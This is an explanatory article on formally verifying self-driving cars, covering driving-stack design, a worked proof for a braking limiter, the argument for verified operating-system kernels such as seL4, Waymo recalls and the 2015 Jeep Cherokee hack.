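# Formal verification of self-driving cars: what can be proved about the AI and about the system beneath it

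## How a self-driving car's software is built, and what a formal guarantee is

The software in a self-driving car reads cameras and other sensors and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. Engineers call this software the driving stack. Some parts of it are ordinary programs written by people. Others are learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on large collections of driving data. Developers train a network when nobody can write down in full what the right output is for every possible image, and the lack of a full specification also makes the trained network hard to check.

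Formal verification checks software by mathematical proof. An engineer writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must do, and then proves that the system, or a model of it, meets the specification for every input the specification covers. Chip designers do this routinely, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, a complete operating-system kernel with such a proof. Cars are harder to verify because a guarantee has to account for the trained networks, the computer they run on and the street outside. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

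### From the camera to the brake

When a car's camera captures a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, a modular pipeline passes the frame through separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this design, which dominated the field for more than two decades. Autoware is a convenient example of such a driving stack because its code is open source.

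The first step is perception, in which a neural network takes the frame and distance measurements from a laser scanner (lidar) and outputs a list of objects with their positions, sizes and orientations. Jung, Paek and Kong (2025) compared Autoware with Baidu's Apollo in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* and found that Autoware combines trained detectors with hand-written geometric methods for this step. Prediction then extends each object's motion a few seconds into the future. Planning computes a trajectory that avoids the predicted positions, in this case one that slows the car before the crossing point, and control turns the trajectory into numbers for the steering and brakes. A localization program runs alongside perception and estimates where the car is.

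Each of these steps has its own timing. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes an Autoware configuration in which localization has a deadline of 20 milliseconds, one timer starts perception every 100 milliseconds, and another starts control every 30 milliseconds. A frame that arrives just after the perception timer fires can wait almost 100 milliseconds before any network processes it.

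The programs exchange data through a layer of software called middleware. Autoware's middleware is ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, which despite its name runs on top of an ordinary operating system. A typical driving scenario involves around 80 connected ROS programs, according to *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Design Space Exploration in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). The middleware breaks a large message, such as a camera frame, into packets, sends them and reassembles them at the other end. This can be slow. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) measured an average of 521.91 milliseconds from perception to decision in a vehicle running Autoware, of which the middleware took 369.45. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels more than nine metres in 521.91 milliseconds. When they let the programs share memory instead of sending packets,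 the average fell to 290.26 milliseconds. However, a program that reads shared memory while another writes to it can pick up corrupted data. These figures come from one vehicle and may not hold for others, but they show that a perfect perception network would not by itself ensure that a car brakes in time.

The operating system sits beneath the middleware. On NVIDIA's car platform it is Linux or QNX, according to the newsletter Turing Post. Its core, the kernel, allots processor time and memory to each program and keeps programs out of one another's memory. Drivers connect the kernel to the cameras and to the accelerator chip that does the neural network's arithmetic. A correct program can still run late on a crowded street. Yano and Azumi stress that the work grows with the number of objects in view, and that competition among the processor, accelerator and memory makes running times hard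 to bound.

The braking command finally leaves the main computer over the car's internal network, the CAN bus, and reaches a small controller that operates the brakes. Some designs add a filter at this point. In openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, a separate microcontroller sits between the driving computer and the bus. It passes control messages only after the driver has switched on cruise control, and stops as soon as the driver presses the brake pedal, as comma.ai explains in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. Autoware instead duplicates parts of localization, planning and control, some of them on a second computer, so that the duplicates can bring the car to an emergency stop.

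### One network in place of the pipeline

The main alternative to the pipeline is an end-to-end network, which maps sensor data directly to driving commands. The idea dates from 1989, with a system called ALVINN. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives its inputs as a camera grid of 30 by 32 units, a laser grid of 8 by 32 and a single feedback unit. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs that encoded how sharply to turn. If every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, the network had about 36,600 adjustable numbers, which made up the whole driving program. Tesla applied the same idea at a far larger scale in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network in that version replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code.

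Developers want to train the whole system together for the final driving behaviour because this avoids, at least in principle, two problems with a pipeline. In a pipeline, one module's mistake becomes the next module's input, so a misread traffic light turns into a wrong path. A perception module that outputs only labelled boxes also discards context that the planner could have used.

The modules of a pipeline pass each other quantities with a meaning, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, moving left". An engineer can write a requirement about these quantities, for example, that if the planner's input contains an object inside the stopping distance, its output must be a braking trajectory. A pure image-to-steering network is harder to prove things about because only the pixels and the final commands have a fixed meaning, and a requirement about pixels is much harder to write.

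Many current systems fall between the two designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) complains that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded, and many networks that carry the label keep explicit maps, objects or trajectories inside. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its model as a whole but keeps objects and road elements as separate outputs. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and the company adds a separate layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes that layer as itself "AI-based", so it may not be the kind of small, explicit program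 that is suited to proof. NVIDIA says that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end network beside a parallel "classical safety stack". These are the companies' own accounts of their products. In every design, the network still needs a kernel, drivers and an accelerator underneath it.

### What a proof covers, on a small example

A verifier is a program that searches for a proof. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes its three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of the system's environment, and a property Φ that S must have. The verifier outputs yes if S satisfies Φ in E. Otherwise it outputs no, usually with a counterexample, which is a specific run in which Φ fails.

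A function that limits a braking command is small enough to verify by hand. Real cars contain similar functions. For example, openpilot limits its steering commands so that moving the car one metre sideways takes at least 0.9 seconds. In *Safety*, comma.ai cites strict coding rules and tests in simulation, on hardware and in vehicles to support its safety code. The invented limiter below takes a requested deceleration r and its previous output p, and returns a new command c. All three are 32-bit whole numbers in millimetres per second squared, so 8000 is roughly the deceleration of an emergency stop on dry asphalt.

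```
c = r
if c > p + 500:  c = p + 500
if c > 8000:     c = 8000
if c < 0:        c = 0
```

The specification covers every 32-bit value of r and every p from 0 to 8000, and it has three clauses:

- range: 0 ≤ c ≤ 8000
- no sudden jump: c ≤ p + 500
- no braking beyond the request: c ≤ max(r, 0)

A short proof covers all 34 trillion combinations of r and p without running the function. After the second line of code, c is the smaller of r and p + 500, so it exceeds neither. The third line can only lower c. The last line changes c only when it is negative, raising it to 0, which is at most p + 500 (because p is at least 0) and at most max(r, 0). The range clause follows from the last two lines of code.

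A test runs the function on chosen inputs and compares the results. Suppose a programmer writes the second line as "if r − p > 500", which is equivalent in ordinary arithmetic but not in 32-bit arithmetic that wraps around at its limits. In 32-bit arithmetic, a request of −2,147,483,648 with p = 1 gives a difference too negative to represent, which wraps to a huge positive number. The function then outputs 501, and the car brakes although the request was for no braking. This input is plausible because common PC processors produce exactly this number when a program converts an invalid decimal value to a 32-bit integer. The fault affects about one combination in a million. A run of ten thousand random tests would miss it 99 times out of 100, and tests with realistic braking requests would always miss it, but an attempted proof would fail at that line.

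With two inputs, a fast computer could still try every combination overnight, but no computer can try every possible camera image. A camera on He and Shi's vehicle has a resolution of 1920 by 1200 pixels, and the number of different greyscale frames at that resolution has more than five million digits.

A function can be proved correct and still be unsafe. A limiter that always returns 0 satisfies all three clauses, but a car using it never brakes. The proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down, and someone must judge separately whether that property is enough for safety.

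The guarantee also assumes that p lies between 0 and 8000. Since p is the function's own previous output, the range clause ensures this in every cycle, as long as p starts at 0 and no other program overwrites it between cycles. The operating system has to enforce that last condition, because the function's four lines of code can't. Engineers call the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold the trusted computing base. For the limiter, it includes the compiler, the processor, the memory that holds p and the kernel that protects that memory. If the guarantee is about what the brakes receive, it also includes every device that can put a braking message on the bus without going through the limiter. The trusted computing base includes the verifier too, unless the verifier produces a proof that a second, simpler program can check.

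*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it can confirm every true property. A crude verifier that tracks only the lowest and highest value of each variable is sound but incomplete. It can prove the limiter's range clause but not the clause about sudden jumps, even though that clause is also true. It computes that c lies between 0 and 8000 and p + 500 between 500 and 8500, but it doesn't track how the two are related, so it returns "don't know". Fast verifiers for neural networks often return "don't know" as well. *FAME* (2026) explains that the limits they compute on the network's output are too loose.

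An unsound verifier, which can declare a faulty program correct, is worse than one that sometimes answers "don't know". For example, a verifier that treated r − p as an ideal integer, with no upper limit, would declare the faulty limiter correct. The annual contest for neural-network verifiers scores answers accordingly, with 10 points for a correct answer, none for "don't know" and minus 150 for a wrong one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the contest still has a similar problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while the networks run on rounded ones.

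How much the environment model E must contain depends on how much of the world the property involves. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that E might be a model of the operating system for a device driver, or a model of the surroundings that respond to the system's actions for a controller. For the limiter, E is just a range of integers. For "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object", E has to include other drivers, pedestrians and the grip of the road. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables for rush-hour traffic in a city, and a model loose enough to allow for everything would produce too many false alarms for engineers to handle.

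Developers narrow the problem by specifying the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they intend the system to work, known as its operational design domain. For example, a domain might be mapped motorways in dry daylight below 100 kilometres per hour. Waymo's service in Austin began inside a fixed geographic boundary, which the company widened as it collected operating data. The domain supplies assumptions for a proof, such as a top speed or a minimum grip, but developers must first define conditions such as "dry" numerically. If it starts to rain, a proof that assumed dry roads no longer applies. The car has to detect the change, quite possibly with the same cameras and networks whose reliability is in question.

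### Malfunction, attack and misjudgement

If the car does not brake in time for the pedestrian at the kerb, the collision could have very different causes, and automotive safety standards treat these separately.

In a malfunction, some component departs from its design. For example, the kernel crashes, a bit in memory flips, or the perception program misses its deadline and the planner uses outdated information about the street. Yano and Azumi argue that engineers cannot rule out rare missed deadlines on present hardware, and that this is why driving stacks have an emergency-stop function. Proof can remove the programming errors in this group, such as the subtraction in the faulty limiter, but it covers hardware faults only if the formal model includes them.

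An attack is a failure that somebody causes on purpose. An intruder might take over the entertainment system and use it to overwrite p in the limiter's memory. A proof that the kernel keeps programs out of one another's memory rules out that route and any other that the kernel's model includes. The proof doesn't protect against an attacker who alters what the camera records, because every program still runs exactly as its developers built it. Seshia and colleagues cite experiments in which a classifier gave the wrong label after changes to its input that a person might not notice.

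In the remaining case, the system works as built, with no fault or attacker, but misjudges the scene. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead while the lanes beside it are clear. A planner that considers only free space would drive past the flames, and Waymo uses a separate vision-language model to suggest another route. In the pedestrian example, the perception network might output an empty list of objects because nothing in its training resembled a person carrying a mattress. The planner then correctly computes a trajectory for an empty road, and the control program sends the limiter a braking request of 0. The clause against braking harder than requested requires the limiter to return 0, so the proof still holds even though the car doesn't brake for the pedestrian.

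## The argument that driving AI needs a verified system beneath it

Even when a perception network recognises a pedestrian, a fault in the operating system may stop the braking command from reaching the brakes. Some researchers conclude that nobody can trust an AI's driving decisions without a proof that the system beneath the AI is correct.

The most prominent advocate of this argument is Gernot Heiser, a professor of operating systems at UNSW Sydney. He helped create the verified kernel seL4, so he has a stake in the answer. In *seL4* (2026), an article for IEEE Reliability Magazine, Heiser claims that a computer system can be only as reliable as its operating system, which controls the machine's resources and enforces its security. Heiser (2018) had already applied this to self-driving cars in a talk that called security a prerequisite for safety. He makes his strongest claim in the keynote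 *Intelligent vehicle security needs a verified operating system* (2023), where he argues that attackers can compromise almost every operating system, and that an operating system they can compromise cannot ensure a vehicle's safety even if all the other critical components work.

*DAVOS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), which presents a different operating system for vehicles, makes the milder claim that a vehicle's operating system bears more responsibility now that one computer runs both the driving programs and a growing set of other applications.

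### The premises

Heiser writes about vehicle software in general. Applied to the decisions of a neural network, his argument runs as follows:

1. Every decision of the driving AI takes effect through the operating system, which runs the network, holds its data and passes on its output.
2. A fault or an intruder in the operating system can alter, delay or suppress the decision.
3. Testing cannot show that the operating system is free of such faults.
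4. Therefore, trust in the decision requires a verified base.

A fault in the operating system can prevent a correct decision from being carried out properly. In *MCS Safety* (2026), a talk on computers that run safety-critical programs alongside less critical ones, Heiser says one program can harm another in two ways, by modifying its data or by affecting its timing. The braking limiter described earlier is vulnerable to both, since another program could overwrite its stored value p or delay it. If a network driver occupies the processor for 300 milliseconds, the limiter still computes the right command, but a car at 40 miles per hour has travelled another five metres by then.

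Some cars have a second device between the main computer and the brakes, which qualifies the claim that every decision passes through the operating system. In openpilot, a microcontroller can block a dangerous command whatever the main computer does, but it can't issue a braking command that the main computer fails to send. Autoware's backup programs run on a second computer, which also needs a reliable operating system. Heiser also doubts that such separation protects against an intruder. In his blog post *No safety without cyber security* (2020), he points out that cars keep entertainment and control on separate networks but connect them through gateways, which an intruder can also attack.

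Heiser claims in *The Open-Source seL4 Kernel* (2017), adapting a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that testing and code inspection can only show that a system is untrustworthy, never that it is trustworthy. His 2026 article supports this with a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, so they would contain thousands of bugs even if code quality has improved since researchers measured that rate. A microkernel, which is a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full hardware privilege, is far smaller, but even one of 10,000 lines would contain 10 to 30 bugs at the same rate. Heiser notes critical vulnerabilities in the commercial microkernel systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. Most bugs could never affect a car's brakes, but nobody can tell whether the undiscovered ones are harmless.

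The conclusion follows only under a strict definition of "trust". Heiser calls a system trustworthy if and only if it behaves exactly as specified, on time and securely. Testing cannot establish this for a large program. But people also trust things in a weaker sense, for which a good record may be enough. Airline passengers, for example, trust a type of aircraft because it rarely crashes, and few of them know or care whether anyone has proved its software correct.

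### Necessary, but not sufficient

Heiser claims only that a verified base is necessary, not that it is sufficient. In his view, a car without one doesn't deserve trust, but a car with one may still need other safeguards. He has seen people confuse the two conditions. In 2017 he submitted a paper which stated that temporal isolation, which stops one program from using up another's processor time, is necessary in computers that mix critical and less critical programs. He recalls that a reviewer replied, "Wrong, temporal isolation is sufficient." The reply doesn't contradict Heiser's statement, since a condition can be both necessary and sufficient. It is also false, because a program that gets all its processor time can still read data that another program has corrupted.

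A driving AI is not made safe just by verifying the system beneath it, because even a perfect operating system would pass on the network's errors. In *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?*, Green gives the example of a car that accelerates because a speck of dust on a camera lens makes its network read a 30 mph sign as 70.

Supporters of seL4 accept that a whole system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proven. Anjana Rajan, who led US national security policy on formal methods at the White House, chose this as the theme of a keynote for the seL4 community's 2026 conference (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, 2026).

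Few systems have a fully verified base. Heiser acknowledged in 2023 that most systems built on the seL4 kernel still depended on a significant amount of unverified code around it.

### How much safety a perfect platform would add

A verified base could be necessary for trust and still prevent very few accidents. Suppose that a car's network causes 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, or one in a million hours of driving, and that the platform beneath it causes 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. These numbers are invented. If either failure is enough to endanger someone, and the two are rare and independent, the rates simply add:

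10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour

A perfect platform would lower the total to 10⁻⁶, removing about 1% of the risk. Making the network ten times better would remove 89%. If the two rates were swapped, a perfect network would remove only about 1%, and nearly all the possible reduction would have to come from the platform.

| Network failures per hour | Platform failures per hour | Total | Share due to the platform |
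|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 1% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 99% |

In the first three rows, the platform stays the same, but its share of the risk rises from 1% to 50% as the network improves. A developer who sensibly ignores the platform today may therefore have to address it later.

A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day drives about 17.5 million hours a year. At the rates in the first row, the networks would cause 17 or 18 dangerous failures a year, and the platforms would cause about one every six years.

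### Why an attacker breaks the arithmetic

In his 2020 post, Heiser says calculations like this one assume that faults are random, rare and independent. He thinks these assumptions are reasonable for physical parts, such as a brake hose, but wrong for software.

The same sequence of events triggers the same software fault every time, so these faults are not random. Suppose the platform in the example fails only when three unusual network messages arrive in a particular order. In ordinary use, this happens to one car in the fleet every six years. An attacker who knows the order can cause the failure at any time, and in all 4,000 cars at once because they run the same software. The figure of 10⁻⁸ is then useless as a forecast, because the risk depends on whether somebody has found the fault, can reach the cars and wants to do harm.

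The assumption that layers of protection fail independently breaks down in a similar way when someone attacks the system. If two layers each fail at random once in 10,000 attempts, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But an attacker with a working exploit for each layer can use one after the other and get through almost every time.

AI is also making faults easier to find. In 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that search software for vulnerabilities. The seven teams together found 54 new ones in four hours of computing time, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). Defenders can use the same tools, but Heiser argued in *ML accelerates the cyber arms race* (2022) that they benefit less, because an attacker can choose where to strike while a defender must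 protect everything, and because people still have to write, test and install every repair. His point about writing repairs is weaker now, since DARPA's contest also required the AI systems to produce patches. But a carmaker still has to test a patch before sending it to thousands of cars on the road.

### Robotaxis that run without a proof

Robotaxis already carry passengers, and regulators have not required verified kernels. A panel description in the seL4 Foundation's abstracts criticizes the continued resistance to requiring formal verification in certification schemes and public policy. Commercial systems such as QNX obtain safety certificates through controlled development, reviews and tests. Heiser's list of civilian uses of seL4 includes electric cars from the Chinese maker NIO but no robotaxi fleet. If every kind of trust required a verified base, passengers and regulators would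 be wrong to trust today's robotaxis.

The recalls of Waymo's robotaxis seem to support this objection, because they concern how the cars drive. For example, Waymo reported one recall to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in May 2026 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit had detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, but it only slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, narrowed the operational design domain by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

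Another recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter motorway construction zones at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The remedy changed how the software recognises construction zones and ranks them against other hazards.

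Waymo cars entered closed motorway lanes eleven more times between 1 October and 9 November, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. California then barred Waymo from its motorways, and the company stopped motorway driving across the United States, as The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

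One of the November recalls concerns police hand signals. Tiền Phong describes a car that correctly stopped for an officer in May, then lost sight of the officer when crossing traffic blocked its view. When the junction looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA is also examining whether a late-2025 recall kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the incidents came after the repair.

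A verified kernel probably wouldn't have prevented any of these events. In the flood, the car detected the water but made a poor choice. At the junction, it recognised the signal but did not keep treating it as in force. Waymo left the "cause" field blank in the flood and construction reports, so a platform fault can't be ruled out, but the remedies changed maps, recognition and priorities.

The recalls are much weaker evidence that the platform is safe. They match the first row of the table, where the networks of a 4,000-car fleet fail dangerously more than once a month and the platforms once in six years. Such a fleet could run for years without a platform recall and still have a serious platform fault. Some failures may also never lead to a recall, such as a computer crash after which the backup stops the car safely.

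The objection therefore largely succeeds for accidental faults. A robotaxi service can earn trust in the weaker sense without a verified base, and judging by the recalls, its developers would prevent more accidents by improving the driving software than by verifying the base. But none of these incidents involved an attacker, so they are little evidence of what an attacker could do.

### The Jeep attack of 2015

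In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a journalist drove it on a motorway near St. Louis. They got in through the entertainment system and rewrote the software of a chip that could send messages on the CAN bus. From miles away, they cut the power to the wheels. In a car park, they disabled the brakes. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to fix the vulnerability.

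As far as anyone knows, the weakness had never caused an accident, so an estimate based on past accidents would have put its failure rate at zero. Yet anyone with the researchers' knowledge could have attacked a large number of cars. The best reply to the objection from robotaxis is that a good safety record measures how a car copes with ordinary traffic but can't reveal a fault that no one has yet exploited. Safety testers may not look for such faults either. Heiser once asked the staff of a car-testing facility how much of their testing concerned cyber-security, and they answered "nothing".

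The reply doesn't show that a proof is necessary. Martin Dehnel-Wild is chief scientist of Kry10, which builds an operating system on seL4. His keynote abstract for the seL4 Foundation's conference describes security as an economic matter, where the aim is to make an attack so costly that adversaries go elsewhere. By that standard, a well-tested but unproved system might be good enough for some products. A robotaxi fleet needs more protection than most because one exploit can work on thousands of identical cars.

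The Jeep also shows why a verified kernel is not enough to stop intruders. Its entertainment unit ran QNX, whose kernel Miller and Valasek didn't have to break. A service on the unit accepted commands from the mobile network without a password, and the chip connected to the CAN bus accepted new software without checking who had written it. A verified kernel set up in the same way would have carried out the same commands. In the slides of a 2018 talk, Heiser therefore asks for both a system architecture designed for security and a "rock-solid" operating system beneath it. In the Jeep, the architecture would have had to deny the entertainment programs any route to the brakes, and the kernel would have had to enforce that separation even after an intruder had taken over those programs.

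## What a verified operating-system kernel guarantees

If the Jeep's kernel had separated the entertainment programs from the brakes, an intruder would have needed a fault in the kernel to reach the brakes. Formal verification aims to rule out such faults. seL4 is the main example because in 2009 it became the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of its C code. Its developers have extended the proofs since then.

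seL4 does very little. Heiser puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, which give each program its own memory, share out processor time, carry messages between programs and pass on signals from devices. Device drivers, file systems and network software run outside the kernel as ordinary programs, so a crash in one of them need not harm the others.

This design prevents many attacks even without a proof. A study of critical Linux vulnerabilities by Heiser's group, cited in *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020), found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical. The proofs address faults inside the kernel, which could let an intruder take control of every program at once.

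### From the specification to the machine code

The chain of proofs starts from an abstract specification, which describes in formal logic what each kernel operation does but not how. For example, it defines what changes when one program sends another a message. The developers proved that the C code is a refinement of this specification, meaning that everything the code can do is something the specification allows. With B for the set of possible behaviours:

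B(C code) ⊆ B(specification)

Suppose the specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready. Code that always picks the ready program with the highest priority is a refinement, because it makes only permitted choices. It would not be a refinement if it sometimes picked a program still waiting for a message. To prove refinement, engineers take each kernel operation, assume that the state of the C program matches the state in the specification when the operation starts, and show that the two still match when it ends. The states therefore match after any sequence of operations.

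Engineers can then reason about the kernel without reading its code. If the specification never lets the entertainment system overwrite the braking limiter's stored value p, neither does the C code. The proof also rules out some kinds of programming error, such as buffer overflows, because the specification does not allow them.

The processor, however, runs machine code compiled from the C code. seL4's developers compile it with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably has bugs. To check the compiler's output, a separate set of tools translates the machine code and the C code into the same simple graph form, splits both into small pieces, and uses automatic solvers to prove that matching pieces do the same thing. This works because compilers change code predictably enough, although no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. If the check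 succeeds, that binary obeys the specification, even if the compiler contains bugs or a deliberate back door.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, lists this last proof for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors in *The seL4 verification project*. It lists none for 64-bit Arm, a more likely choice for a car's main computer, so developers using it still have to trust the compiler.

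### One program with the right to brake

A refinement proof would succeed even if the kernel's specification let every program write to the brakes. The developers therefore proved that the specification enforces three security properties: integrity, confidentiality and availability. Integrity means that no program can change data without permission. Confidentiality means that no program can learn information without permission. Availability means that no program can block another's permitted use of a resource.

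These properties carry over from the specification to the code, but the confidentiality proof needs a specification that leaves open no choice the code could base on a secret. For example, if the specification leaves open which program runs next, the code could base that choice on a secret, and other programs could learn the secret by observing which program runs.

seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is a token that refers to one object, such as a page of memory, a communication channel or a share of processor time, and lists what its holder may do with that object. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so programs cannot forge them, and it carries out an operation only for a program that presents the right one.

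A car might run a planner, the braking limiter, a driver for the CAN bus and an entertainment system. When the car starts, one initial program holds the capabilities to all free memory and hands out rights to the others. The planner gets a capability to send requests to the limiter. Only the limiter gets a capability to send brake commands to the CAN driver, and only the CAN driver gets access to the bus hardware. The entertainment system gets access to the screen and speakers. An intruder who takes over the entertainment system can run any code there but can't send a brake command without first receiving the capability from a program that holds it and has a channel for passing it on.

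The CAN driver itself can still put any message on the bus, so it belongs to the trusted computing base along with the kernel.

Most operating systems allow or refuse a request based on which program makes it, which leaves a loophole known as the confused deputy. Suppose a diagnostics program can write to both a log and the file that holds the brake calibration. The entertainment system has no access to the calibration file, but it asks the diagnostics program to save a report under that file's name. The operating system checks only the diagnostics program's permissions, so it allows the report to overwrite the calibration. With capabilities, the entertainment system would have to supply its own capability for the file, which it doesn't have.

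Capabilities also protect the supply of memory. seL4 never allocates memory for its own records from a common pool. To start another thread, a program must give the kernel some of its own memory for that thread's records, so an entertainment system that starts thousands of threads exhausts only its own share.

All of this depends on which components receive which capabilities. If an engineer mistakenly gives the entertainment system a capability for the CAN driver, the kernel will let it use the driver. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, a developer can write down the intended distribution of capabilities in a formal language, and a verified program sets it up when the system starts. The Foundation lists that proof for only one board, which has a 32-bit Arm processor. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, has begun the equivalent proof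 for 64-bit Arm.

An experiment with Boeing's autonomous helicopter, the ULB, shows how much security depends on dividing the software into separate programs. Heiser's partners in a DARPA programme first put seL4 underneath the helicopter's existing Linux software, but this step alone added no security. They then moved the critical functions into separate programs and left the camera software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs its own copy of Linux. Professional attackers, who had easily broken into the original system, could take over this copy of Linux but could not break out of the virtual machine. The team was confident enough to demonstrate an attack in flight.

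### What the proof cost

The first proof of functional correctness showed that 8,500 lines of C match the kernel's specification. It took 200,000 lines of proof, or about 24 for every line of C, and 11 person-years, not counting work on tools that other projects could reuse. People wrote most of the steps by hand, and the program Isabelle/HOL checked them. The proofs now exceed a million lines. When a change to the kernel breaks a proof, developers must repair the proof before adding the change to the main version.

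Verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. One likely reason is that each operation must preserve the facts that the proofs about all the other operations rely on. Going from 10 operations and 10 such facts to 20 of each raises the number of combinations to check from 100 to 400. By this rule, a kernel with a specification five times as large would have taken about 275 person-years to verify instead of 11.

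Dividing the kernel into independent modules would reduce the cost. If a specification of size n splits into k equal modules, the effort is proportional to

k × (n/k)² = n²/k

so five modules would bring the 275 person-years down to 55. Heiser calls this "highly optimistic" because the modules together would almost certainly need a longer specification than the undivided kernel. A minimal kernel is also hard to divide, since its functions depend heavily on one another. It is cheaper to leave as much as possible outside the kernel, where engineers can verify small programs separately or rely on isolation to contain their faults.

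Heiser maintains that the verified kernel cost no more than conventional development for the most demanding applications. He still thinks the cost is justified only for software that many products can reuse.

### Guaranteeing time

Functional correctness puts no limit on how long an operation takes. If the kernel took half a second to deliver the limiter's command, the proof would still hold.

Engineers therefore also need the kernel's worst-case execution time, the longest that any of its operations can take. The usual method is to run a kernel under heavy load, record the longest delay and add a safety margin, but an untested combination of events might exceed even that. seL4's developers instead calculated an upper limit from the machine code and the published timings of an older Arm processor. To shorten delays, the kernel splits its few long operations into short steps and checks after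 each one whether a device needs attention.

The analysis became outdated when Arm stopped publishing the timings. In March 2026 Heiser wrote that his group had re-established it for open-source RISC-V processors. However, the seL4 Foundation's September conference programme still listed the analysis for the kernel version with time budgets among the group's current activities.

Time budgets are meant for mixed-criticality computers, where safety-critical and less critical programs share a processor. In Heiser's example, a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processor time every 100 milliseconds runs alongside a network driver. If the loop has priority, the driver may have to wait 20 milliseconds and lose incoming data, but the loop may never run if the driver has priority and gets stuck.

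The mixed-criticality version of seL4 solves this by controlling processor time with capabilities too. Each of these capabilities contains a budget and a period. The driver gets the higher priority, so it can respond quickly, but it may run for only 2 microseconds in every 10. Over 100 milliseconds this gives:

- driver: at most 10,000 × 2 µs = 20 ms
- left for other programs: 100 ms − 20 ms = 80 ms

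The loop needs only 20 of the remaining 80 milliseconds. Even if the driver uses its entire budget, the loop can run for 8 of every 10 microseconds, so it finishes after 20 / 0.8 = 25 milliseconds. A network driver that would otherwise hold the processor for 300 milliseconds, as in the earlier example of the delayed limiter, would lose it after 2 microseconds.

Switching between the programs also takes time. If each switch took half a microsecond (an invented figure), two switches per period would leave the loop 7 microseconds in every 10, and it would finish after about 29 milliseconds. The loop would still meet its deadline, but engineers can guarantee this only if they have a proven limit on the kernel's own running time.

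Some programs share a service, such as file storage. The kernel can count the time the service spends on a request as the caller's running time, so the entertainment system cannot use up other programs' time by flooding the service with requests.

Aircraft systems traditionally give each program a fixed slot in a repeating schedule. This also protects the critical programs, but a device driver has to wait for its slot, and when a program finishes early, no other program can use the remaining time. The waste can be large because each slot must be long enough for the program's worst-case running time, which may be orders of magnitude longer than its typical running time.

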